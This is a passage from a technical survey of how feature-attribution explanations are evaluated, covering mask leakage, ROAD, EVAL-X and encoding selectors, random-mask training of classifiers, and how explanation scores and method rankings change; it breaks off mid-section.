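Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. A selector, a program that chooses which features to show as the explanation, keeps only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and the top-right pixel of every dog picture, and turns everything else grey. Corner pixels are background and carry no information about the animal, so the explanation is worthless.

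A new classifier trained on these pictures soon learns that a visible pixel on the left means cat and one on the right means dog. It reaches 100 per cent accuracy without using the colour of either pixel, because the mask reveals the class. A tester who keeps the selected features and retrains would conclude that one pixel is a complete explanation.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measure the leak with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed positions) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

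$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is all the class information in the altered image, which limits the accuracy of a retrained classifier. The first term on the right is the part that comes from the remaining pixel values, which is the part the tester wants. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add to the altered image. It offsets the leak, but if the filler is easy to recognise, the altered image already reveals the mask and the third term is zero. In the cats and dogs example, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so everything the retrained classifier learns about the class comes from the mask.

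Masking where a correct attribution points can also leak the label. Rong and colleagues imagine a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, but removing it leaves a hole that shows where it was, so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a poor score. Madsen and colleagues describe an equivalent for text. If the attribution points to "bad" in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews only, and any review that still contains it must be positive. In the same question-answering task where Integrated Gradients scored −27.9, they saw accuracy rise slightly as masking went on, a sign of such a leak.

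Leakage makes an attribution look worse than it is when the tester removes the top-ranked features, because it keeps accuracy up, and better than it is when the tester keeps them. It also distorts the comparison with random removal, because a random mask has no class information to leak. This may explain some of the cases in ROAR where a method did worse than random.

Rong and colleagues trained a network to predict the class of CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone, given as black-and-white patterns without the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. Another small network identified the filler pixels in altered images with almost no errors.

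### Hiding the mask

Their own solution is to make the filler hard to recognise by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the computer solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant filler and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new filler, it was 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new filler moved SmoothGrad from last to first among four variants of Integrated Gradients, and VarGrad came last. So at least on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's bad reputation from ROAR seems to be due in large part to leakage,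 and VarGrad's success in ROAR did not carry over to the new test.

Retraining also mattered less. Rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the constant filler. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD scores a method in 33 seconds, while ROAR takes 3,903 seconds.

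ROAD still depends on the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring an attribution, or replacing each score with the highest one nearby, improves the attribution's ROAD score in most comparisons. Neither operation uses the classifier, so neither can add information about how the classifier works. Filling in deleted pixels with an average of their neighbours also partly restores what the tester meant to delete, as filling in plausible snow behind a husky does.

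### Drawing the mask at random

Random-mask training leaves the mask visible but uninformative about the class. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose a coin toss decides which corner pixel to keep. The table shows how often each combination of class and mask occurs.

| | Selector keeps top-left | Selector keeps top-right | Coin keeps top-left | Coin keeps top-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
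| dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the selector chooses which pixel to show, a visible pixel on the left means the image is certainly a cat. If a coin flip chooses, the probability of a cat is 0.5 whichever pixel is visible, so the pixel's position doesn't help a classifier predict the class.

The proof that Hesse and colleagues give for the general case takes two lines. The mutual information between class and mask is

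$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the mask and $H(M \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If the trainer draws the mask without regard to the class, knowing the class doesn't help to guess the mask, so the two are equal and $I(C;M) = 0$. Rong and colleagues define leakage as the case where $I(C;M)$ exceeds the offsetting term in their equation. That term is never negative, so zero cannot exceed it. The same argument rules out masks that follow the content of a picture, such as the outline of an object, because the outline may depend on the class.

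The proof covers the masks used in training. In an ordinary deletion test, the attribution determines which features are removed, so the masks may well depend on the class. But the random masks in training carry no information about the class, so an ideal classifier doesn't learn to infer the class from the mask. It still outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of each class given the visible features. For a lone corner pixel that is 0.5, whether the pixel is on the left or the right, so the test exposes the selector. Hesse and colleagues avoid this complication because their test deletes each of the 16 patches in turn, regardless of the attribution.

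Random masking also avoids the computation of repeated retraining. Training doesn't involve any attribution, so a classifier trained once can test every attribution method at every level the masks cover.

### Catching selectors that encode the label

The cheating selector is a realistic concern. Some explanation methods, among them L2X and INVASE, train a selector together with a predictor that sees only the selected features. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions and keeps the number of selected features small, through either a penalty or a fixed limit. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, a pair penalized for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one. The selector classifies the input itself and passes the answer to the predictor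 through its choice of position.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single selected pixel. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) reports that VIBI, another such method, reached 72 per cent from one pixel in an irrelevant part of the picture. ROAR would not detect these selectors, because its retrained classifier would learn the same code as the predictor.

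To catch them, Jethani and colleagues train a surrogate evaluator called EVAL-X, a second model used only to score explanations. During training, each feature has an even chance of being masked, and EVAL-X learns to predict the label from what is left. The training is similar to the recipes for mask-trained classifiers, but EVAL-X receives no separate supply of intact inputs and is not the model that makes the predictions. Whether its scores are valid for that model is a separate question. They also built their own explanation method, REAL-X, which trains the predictor only on random masks so that the predictor and selector can't develop a shared code. As a control, BASE-X uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

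| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on MNIST | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4 per cent is close to guessing. Some of the fall may have occurred because L2X's selections were out-of-distribution for EVAL-X, since coin tosses almost never leave just one of 784 pixels visible, as with long texts. But a single pixel gives little information about the digit, so a low score is right in any case. Jethani and colleagues also compared EVAL-X with separate models, each trained on one particular subset of features, and found that the evaluations were similar.

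The selectors failed in the same way on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent and BASE-X from 74.3 to 51.7, with about half of the images in each class. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These rankings are a useful independent check because scoring with EVAL-X favours REAL-X, as both rely on predictors trained in the same way. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* criticises REAL-X for finding the key features only for that particular predictor. The rankings can't resolve this criticism, since the radiologists judged whether the regions made medical sense and not whether another classifier used them.

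Selectors can also hide information in a less obvious way, by leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan will best predict the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray might do better if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to show without ever showing the result itself, and the predictor will infer it from the image it receives.

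They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature decides which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time, whereas L2X did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. The tradeoff was more false positives. On one of the three datasets, 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

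### What counts as encoding

EVAL-X stops a selector from encoding the label in the positions it selects, but the selector can still choose which genuine evidence to show. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical selector classifies a review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then shows "disappointed". A model trained on random masks will correctly treat "disappointed" as evidence of a negative review, so the selection passes the test even though that word played no part in the selector's classification.

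*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) turns this into an attack and tests it on film reviews. One of its two methods takes a classifier's predicted label and picks tokens typical of that label, without consulting the classifier again. From 10 such tokens, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7 per cent of the time, well enough that the test did not flag the explanations as encoded. The other method, based on majority voting, needed 50 tokens to pass on accuracy.

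A precise definition came from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if the fact that the selector chose these features helps to predict the label, beyond what the values of the features reveal. In symbols, it encodes if, for some set $S$ and some visible values,

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) \neq p(y \mid x_S)$$

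For the corner pixels, the left side is 1 for the correct class and the right side is 0.5. Puli and colleagues call an explanation that doesn't encode "what you see is what you get", because the reader sees all the informative inputs that went into producing it.

Existing tests differ in how well they detect encoding. A weak detector gives its best score to an explanation that doesn't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, and ROAR is neither.

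EVAL-X can fail in the two-feature example (A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent) if a third feature, D, always gives the class away. A selector can use D, without ever showing it, to show A when A is right and B otherwise. The evaluator follows whichever feature it is given, so it is right in the 90 per cent of cases where it is given A and in four-fifths of the rest, a total of 98 per cent. An honest explanation that always shows A scores only 90 per cent and ranks below the encoded one. The best score still goes to an honest explanation, because one that always shows D scores 100 per cent. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which they prove to be a strong detector.

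Popular attribution methods can produce the same kind of selection without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compute their scores for a particular class, and that their explanations can make that class look more likely than it is. When A is evidence for positive and B for negative, an attribution for the positive class ranks A first, and showing A alone raises the probability of positive from 0.692 to 0.9. Sufficiency is then −0.208, which counts as excellent.

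## Does the training bring deleted inputs into distribution?

In theory, a classifier trained on random masks gives the right output for any input with parts deleted. A real network sees only a limited number of masked copies, so researchers have to check whether the training worked. The simplest check is accuracy, because a classifier that has learned to use what is left of an input should still get many of the labels right. Three of the groups that proposed random-mask training measured this, two on text and one on images. One of the three also ran a statistical test on the network's internal activations.

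### Accuracy on randomly masked text

Hase and colleagues used two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words and compared five ways of doing so: cutting the words out, blocking attention to them, or replacing them with the MASK token, the zero vector or words that BERT predicts. For each condition they trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

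Every operator removes the same words, so each destroys the same information. Any difference in accuracy between operators must therefore come from how the gaps appear in the classifier's input.

For standard classifiers, the choice of operator had a large effect on accuracy. The MASK token and blocked attention reduced it least. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with MASK, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower when words were cut out than when attention was blocked. Filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it is the only operator that leaves no visible sign of deletion.

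Some of that last difference may come from the number of masks used. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per input and took a majority vote over the classifier's ten predictions. They used only one mask for the operator that fills the gaps, because filling them was so slow. When 80 per cent of the words are missing, any given word is visible in at least one of ten masks with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. The vote therefore uses far more of the text than a single masked copy contains, and all the accuracies based on it are probably higher than they would be for a single masked copy.

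Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on masked inputs only for BERT on SNLI, with ten seeds for each of the four faster operators. These classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs than standard ones. The differences between operators almost vanished, although blocked attention and the zero vector still differed by 2.23 points with 80 per cent of the words removed.

Both kinds of classifier received inputs with the same amount of information left, but the mask-trained kind was 22.9 points more accurate. The standard kind was therefore failing to use information that was still there. This is good evidence that distribution shift caused a large part of the original drop in accuracy.

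Accuracy on masked inputs does not show that the shift is gone, because nobody knows the highest accuracy that the remaining words allow. One way to estimate it is to train a separate classifier only on inputs with one kind of deletion, as Hooker and colleagues did for images with 90 per cent of the pixels missing. Jethani and colleagues made a similar comparison for EVAL-X, but Hase and colleagues did not.

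Their experiment also only partly tests their original worry about the random seed. A direct test would check whether classifiers trained with different seeds give the same outputs for the same masked inputs. Comparing accuracy is a weaker test, since two equally accurate classifiers can get different inputs wrong.

### Accuracy on intact text

If the training made classifiers much worse at their ordinary task, few people would use it. Hase and colleagues compared accuracy on intact inputs for six tasks, using blocked attention as the operator:

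| Task | Standard | Mask-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.84% | 85.08% | −0.76 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 74.16% | 73.76% | −0.40 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.66% | 89.72% | +0.06 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 58.81% | 57.35% | −1.46 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.89% | 92.43% | −0.46 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96% | 67.76% | −1.20 |

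The average loss is 0.7 points. The two classifiers' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on every task (for Evidence Inference they are about 3 points either way). But five of the six changes are losses, and Hase and colleagues call the gap small but consistent. Each figure comes from the best of ten seeds, chosen by validation accuracy, so the table gives little information about how a typical training run would turn out.

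Madsen and colleagues found that training on masked inputs did not reduce performance on average. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 datasets with five seeds each. On some datasets the mask-trained classifiers did slightly better than standard ones, and the team suggests that masking acts as a regulariser, discouraging the network from memorising its training examples.

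Madsen and colleagues' average leaves out the runs that failed to converge, so the finding of no loss applies only to runs that succeeded. The failures occurred on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two artificial tasks that ask questions about short generated stories. In the worst case, three of five runs were unstable, and only with the larger RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues show the failed runs in the results for each dataset. They think better training settings would fix the problem, since the default settings were not meant for artificial data. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

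Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap of 0.7 points. They used different base models and removal operators, and Hase and colleagues removed at least half of the words from every masked copy, whereas Madsen and colleagues drew the removal rate uniformly. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time. The drop in performance is small in both studies.

### Text with every word masked

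It is usually impossible to say how accurate a classifier should be on a masked input, unless the whole input is masked. Madsen and colleagues point out that a fully masked text reveals only its length, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. For SST-2, that baseline is 51 per cent.

On blank text, standard classifiers did worse than a baseline that predicts from class frequencies alone, so their answers reflect something other than missing information. Mask-trained classifiers matched the baseline.

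Madsen and colleagues also tried training on intact text only, using masked validation data to choose which saved version of the classifier to keep. Unexpectedly, this often worked well too, probably because some saved versions had not yet lost what they learned about the MASK token in pretraining. If so, some of the benefit is available without any masked training data, at least for models pretrained with such a token.

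The baseline is weak for many of the datasets. In 11 of the 16, the input is a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question, and only one is masked. The visible question may make one answer more likely, and a good classifier could use it to beat the baseline.

Accuracy also ignores probabilities, which deletion tests depend on. Suppose that one classifier gives a blank SST-2 sentence a 0.51 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.99. Both have an accuracy of 51 per cent on blank text if positive is the more common class, but only the first gives the output that the theory calls for. If both give an intact sentence a 0.97 probability of being positive, removing every word produces a comprehensiveness of 0.46 with the first classifier and −0.02 with the second.

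### A statistical test of the activations

For text that is only partly masked, Madsen and colleagues used a test called MaSF, which they borrowed from computer vision. The name stands for its three operations: max, Simes and Fisher. The test compares the network's internal activations on a new input with its activations on a reference set. It works as follows:

1. Take a validation set and mask it in the same random way as the training data. Run the classifier on it and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for each word position.
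2. For each activation, keep only the largest value across the word positions. Over the whole validation set, this gives a distribution of typical values for each of several thousand activations.
3. Run the classifier on a test input from which the top-ranked words are missing, and again keep the largest values. For each activation, find the share of validation values that are lower and the share that are higher. The smaller share is the p-value.
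4. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and then combine the layers by Fisher's method. After each step, compare the result with the results for validation inputs to turn it back into a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values of all the test inputs by Simes's method. If the final value is below 0.05, the masked test set counts as out-of-distribution.

If there are 1,000 validation inputs and a test input's activation is higher than 990 of them, for example, the p-value is 0.01. On its own this means little, because among thousands of activations a few will always be unusual by chance. Simes's method corrects for this. It sorts the $N$ p-values from the smallest, $q_1$, to the largest, $q_N$, and computes

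$$\min_i \frac{N q_i}{i}$$

With four p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.60, so the combined value is 0.04. Fisher's method adds up logarithms across the layers,

$$-2 \sum_l \log p_l$$

and this sum becomes large either when one layer is very unusual or when many layers are slightly unusual.

Madsen and colleagues ran the test on inputs masked according to attributions. For every attribution method in their comparison, they masked words in the same steps as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining, and tested the inputs at each step. Only the mask-trained classifiers passed consistently.

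One exception was BoolQ, where masked text did not consistently appear out-of-distribution even for the standard classifier. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the training set of 7,542 examples was too small to make RoBERTa completely forget the MASK token. They mention no such exception for MRPC, a paraphrase task with fewer than half as many examples, so size may not be the whole explanation.

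The other exception counts against the mask-trained classifiers. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, they failed the test once every word was masked, even though their accuracy on the same inputs was fine. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test. Because the masking rate is drawn uniformly, the reference set contains very few texts that are almost fully masked, so such texts look unusual. But the training inputs are masked in the same way. Half of them have masks, and one in twenty of those has a masking rate above 95 per cent, which is about 200 of bAbI-2's 8,000 examples per pass. Fully masked text is therefore rare in training too, so it may be fair for the test to flag it, although the accuracy suggests that the classifier handles it anyway.

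### What passing the test means

The test's null hypothesis is that the masked inputs are in distribution. A low p-value is evidence against it, but a high one only means that the test detected no difference. Madsen and colleagues say that nobody can prove statistically that inputs are in distribution, and that researchers can only keep checking with different methods, of which there are few.

MaSF could miss some differences. It compares activations one at a time, so an unusual combination of individually ordinary values may go undetected. It also keeps only the maximum over word positions, which discards the values at all other positions.

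MaSF's results also depend on the reference set, which is validation data prepared in the same way as the training data. For a mask-trained classifier, the reference therefore includes masked text, while for a standard classifier it contains only intact text. A standard classifier fails when masked text produces different activations from intact text, and a mask-trained classifier passes when text masked by an attribution produces activations similar to those for randomly masked text. If a mask-trained classifier responded badly to all masked text, the test would not detect this. Madsen and colleagues therefore say that MaSF results need to be read alongside accuracy, because the test does not measure how well the classifier performs.

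Still, the two checks complement each other. Accuracy on fully masked text shows that the classifier has learned something sensible about missing words, and MaSF gives some reason to think this also holds for the masks that attributions produce.

### Images with one patch missing

Hesse and colleagues tested 11 image classifiers on ImageNet before and after random-mask training. They divided each picture into 16 patches and deleted the one whose removal hurt the prediction most, so a picture counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right whichever patch is missing. The table shows accuracy for six of the classifiers, the last two of which are designed to make their predictions easier to explain.

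| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch deleted, before | Worst patch deleted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 70.55% | 30.84% | 43.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88% | 75.81% | 34.13% | 38.26% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 47.36% | 55.21% |

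All 11 networks improved on damaged pictures, by 4.13 to 12.58 points. On intact pictures, seven improved, one stayed the same and three got worse by at most 0.67 points.

The gains on intact pictures may come from extra training rather than from the masks. The networks received 30 additional passes through ImageNet, and Hesse and colleagues do not compare them with copies that received the same number of passes on intact pictures only. Extra training alone could explain ResNet-50's gain of 0.8 points on intact pictures, and perhaps BagNet-33's gain of 4.16 points, but it is much less likely to explain ResNet-50's gain of 12.03 points on damaged pictures.

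Deleting the worst patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.18 points before fine-tuning and 22.95 points after it, so the training removed about a third of the drop. Hesse and colleagues attribute the rest to the loss of important information. They are probably right about most of it, since the worst patch will often contain the object's most distinctive part. But as with text, we can't tell from accuracy alone how much is due to lost information and how much to the network still handling gaps imperfectly.

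### Random masks in training, chosen masks in testing

Random training rarely produces the masks that an attribution chooses.

Suppose a review has 20 words, four of which express an opinion. A good attribution ranks those four first, so a test that deletes 20 per cent of the words masks exactly those four. A random choice of four words has a 1 in 4,845 chance of being the same set. Even a random mask that hides half the review covers all four only about 4 per cent of the time.

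There are 184,756 ways to hide half of 20 words. Hase and colleagues train for ten passes through the data, which gives each example ten masked copies, and on average 2.5 of them hide half of the words. If all 50,000 training examples used for SNLI had 20 words, training would produce about 125,000 half-masked copies, fewer than the number of possible patterns.

The problem is less severe than these numbers suggest, because a network doesn't need to be trained on every mask pattern, just as it doesn't need to be trained on every possible review. Ideally, it learns the right output for every subset of words that training can produce, even the rare ones. But chosen masks are all unusual in the same way, since they remove the opinion words and leave the rest. Training includes few such texts, so the network's seed and prior can affect its output more.

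Explanation methods that search for a good score may add to the problem. The search methods that Hase and colleagues use try up to 1,000 masks for one input and keep the best. If the classifier is too confident or not confident enough on a few of these masks, the search is likely to find them.

Hase and colleagues measured robustness only on random masks, so their gain of up to 22.9 points is not direct evidence about masks chosen using attributions. Madsen and colleagues tested chosen masks because of this concern, but their statistical test cannot confirm its null hypothesis that the masked inputs are in distribution.

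The gap disappears when only one patch is deleted, because training covers all 16 cases. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training pictures, so each of the 16 positions is missing from about 40,000 pictures in every pass. Deleting the worst patch also covers any patch an attribution could choose. If eight of the 16 patches were missing, there would be 12,870 possible masks.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match for text would require training on masks from the explanation methods themselves. This could require running the classifier up to 1,000 times as often during training. To reduce the computation, they tried using real explanations only in the final pass, but this still took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the network's weights changed. The resulting deletion scores were sometimes similar to those of standard classifiers, which they took as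 a sign that the classifiers had not become as robust. Training on such masks would also bring back mask leakage.

A more practical step would be to repeat the accuracy measurements with chosen masks and a suitable reference classifier. For instance, researchers could compare the mask-trained classifier with one trained only on texts stripped of the opinion words in a fixed dictionary. Using a fixed list avoids computing explanations during training, although the masks could still reveal the class.

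### Larger models

The largest text classifier in these experiments has 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Madsen and colleagues argue that language models have enough spare capacity to learn to handle masks in addition to their main task. This suggests that larger models should find it easier, but the unstable runs in their experiments occurred only with the larger of the two RoBERTa models.

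Direct replications on much larger classifiers seem to be rare. Work on large language models often changes how inputs are removed instead of how the model is trained. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares attribution methods on six models, notes that deleting tokens can shift the distribution, so many implementations replace them with a baseline token. This keeps the text the same length but doesn't train the model to interpret the baseline token.

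The closest thing to a large-scale follow-up is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Madsen co-authored. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked text instead of only predicting the next word. Training this kind of model involves drawing a noise level between 0 and 1 for each text and masking each token with that probability, much as in masked fine-tuning. The loss is the cross-entropy on the masked tokens. Masking is therefore part of pretraining from the start, on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the developers don't have to add it later.

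According to the paper, this gives the model a learned representation of having no information at a position, so removing features is in-distribution "by construction". The argument is sound for random masks, and the model trains enough to see rare mask patterns much more often than a classifier fine-tuned on a few thousand examples would. But the argument rests only on the training procedure, and the same argument could be made for masked fine-tuning, where Madsen and colleagues still thought they needed to test the masks produced from attributions.

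## How do explanation scores and method rankings change?

Random-mask training can change a deletion score in three ways. The classifier may rely on different words, even when the input is intact. An attribution method may then rank the words differently because it computes its ranking from the new weights. The classifier will also respond differently to the masked inputs in the test, even if the ranking stays the same.

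Let $T(e,f)$ be the score of attribution $e$ when the tester runs classifier $f$ on the masked inputs. If $f_0$ is a standard classifier, $f_1$ is its mask-trained counterpart, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the attributions that one method computes from them, then

$$T(e_1,f_1) - T(e_0,f_0) = \underbrace{T(e_1,f_1) - T(e_0,f_1)}_{\text{new attributions}} + \underbrace{T(e_0,f_1) - T(e_0,f_0)}_{\text{new classifier in the test}}$$

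Separating the two parts requires scoring the standard classifier's attributions on the mask-trained classifier, but researchers have mostly reported only the total.

### Scores on text

Hase and colleagues trained ten standard and ten mask-trained BERT classifiers for each of six tasks, and scored explanations of 500 test inputs per task. Their main comparison covers eight explanation methods, of which LIME and Integrated Gradients produce attributions and the other six search for a good set of words to keep or remove. The simplest search method, random search, tries random masks and keeps the one with the best score, so it is very different from a random ranking. Parallel Local Search, which they introduced, runs ten searches side by side. Each starts from a random mask, proposes small changes to it and accepts a change only if the score improves. Most methods were limited to 1,000 passes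 through the classifier per explanation.

The table gives the scores for random search in percentage points. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

| Task | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, mask-trained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
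| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness is worse for the mask-trained classifiers on all six tasks. Sufficiency is much worse on SNLI. On the other tasks it changes by less than five points, with a slight improvement on BoolQ.

The standard classifiers' score on SNLI looks implausibly good. A sufficiency of −1.54 means that the search found extracts that made the classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. SNLI inputs have about 24 tokens, and the sparsest setting keeps only two. Two words are rarely enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another, so a classifier that responded sensibly to missing words should usually lose some confidence.

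Hase and colleagues explain that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are easier to optimise when masked inputs are out-of-distribution, because a search can more easily find words that send the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the visible words always justify a probability of 0.6, and a mask-trained classifier's outputs stay between 0.55 and 0.65. A search can then find an output of at most 0.65. Now suppose a standard classifier's output for a masked input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent outputs is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so a search over 1,000 masks will find a highest output of about 0.999 and a lowest of about 0.001. These outputs give excellent scores on both measures, even though they are unrelated to the choice of words.

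The SST-2 test inputs were short enough to try every possible mask. The best possible sufficiency worsened from −0.91 for standard classifiers to 2.68 for mask-trained ones, and the best possible comprehensiveness fell from 56.29 to 49.26. The scores therefore got worse because the best achievable scores changed, not because the search became less effective.

Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because training on incomplete inputs helps a classifier use other words that carry the same information when one is missing. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell by 24 points while sufficiency improved. This fits that explanation better than a pure artefact of the search, which would probably have inflated both of the standard classifiers' scores. But the question stays visible in BoolQ, which makes sufficiency easier to achieve, so the comparison is only suggestive.

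Some weaker methods improved. The sufficiency of Integrated Gradients got better on all five tasks in the main comparison, from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI and from 20.78 to 9.05 on BoolQ. Integrated Gradients does not search for extreme outputs, so its scores had depended less on them before they disappeared. The gap in sufficiency between the best and worst of the eight methods narrowed on all five tasks, from 45 points to 20 on SNLI.

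Hase and colleagues warn against preferring standard classifiers on the grounds that they seem easier to explain. A high score is weak evidence of a good explanation if it comes from the classifier's arbitrary responses to masked inputs.

### Rankings on text

A change in scores need not change the order of the methods. Here are the ranks for sufficiency on SNLI, with the scores in brackets:

| Method | Standard | Mask-trained |
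|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | 1 (−1.65) | 1 (14.16) |
| Random search | 2 (−1.54) | 3 (15.38) |
| Ordered Search | 3 (−1.45) | 2 (15.06) |
| Taylor Search | 4 (6.91) | 5 (28.00) |
| Anchors | 5 (11.93) | 6 (30.96) |
| Gradient Search | 6 (17.55) | 8 (33.98) |
| LIME | 7 (20.00) | 4 (27.08) |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 (43.76) | 7 (32.91) |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 18, so the rank correlation is

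$$1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} = 0.79$$

LIME's score gets worse, but it moves up three places because the scores of the methods just above it worsen more. This makes some sense, because LIME uses the outputs for many masked copies, so a single extreme output affects it less than it affects a search that keeps only the best mask.

SNLI sufficiency is the least stable case. The same calculation gives correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 for sufficiency on the other four tasks in the main comparison and for comprehensiveness on all five. Parallel Local Search came first in every comparison except comprehensiveness on MultiRC with mask-trained classifiers, where LIME scored 28.57 and Parallel Local Search scored 26.96.

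The best-scoring method can also change when less computation is available. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with a total of 1,000 passes across all four sparsity levels. LIME can use the same attribution at every level, whereas a search method has only 250 passes per level. On BoolQ, Parallel Local Search still had better comprehensiveness than LIME with standard classifiers (54.85 to 52.03), but LIME did better with mask-trained classifiers (36.26 to 31.98).

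### Rankings on images

Hesse and colleagues test attribution methods by deleting one patch of a picture at a time. A method's score is the rank correlation between its total attribution in each patch and the drop in the model's output when that patch is deleted, averaged over the pictures. They ranked the methods by this score on a standard ResNet-50 and on a fine-tuned copy, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.89.

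Random-mask training changed the ranking about as much as increasing the number of patches from 16 to 64, which gave a correlation of 0.90. Using four patches instead of 16 gave 0.93. Replacing the zero filler with random values, in both training and testing, gave 0.99, and a blurred filler gave 0.96.

The top-ranked methods changed, however. Before fine-tuning, methods based on class activation maps, which make coarse heat maps from a network's late layers, did best. After fine-tuning, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random pixel values instead of a black image did best among the methods that work with any network, with a score of 0.25. Class activation maps still did quite well. Hesse and colleagues take the change as a reason to fine-tune before testing, but it doesn't show that the earlier ranking was wrong. Fine-tuning changed both the attributions and the drops, and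 either change could explain why the activation maps lost their lead.

### Do methods that mask become more faithful?

Madsen and colleagues argue that random-mask training should help leave-one-out more than gradient methods. Leave-one-out, unlike gradient methods, masks each word in turn and records the change in the output, so it needs a classifier that gives sensible outputs for masked inputs.

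They scored each method as in Recursive ROAR, recomputing the attribution after each masking step, but did not retrain the classifier. The table gives the area between each method's accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, in percentage points, for two of their 16 datasets. Signed attributions distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, while absolute ones use only the size of each score.

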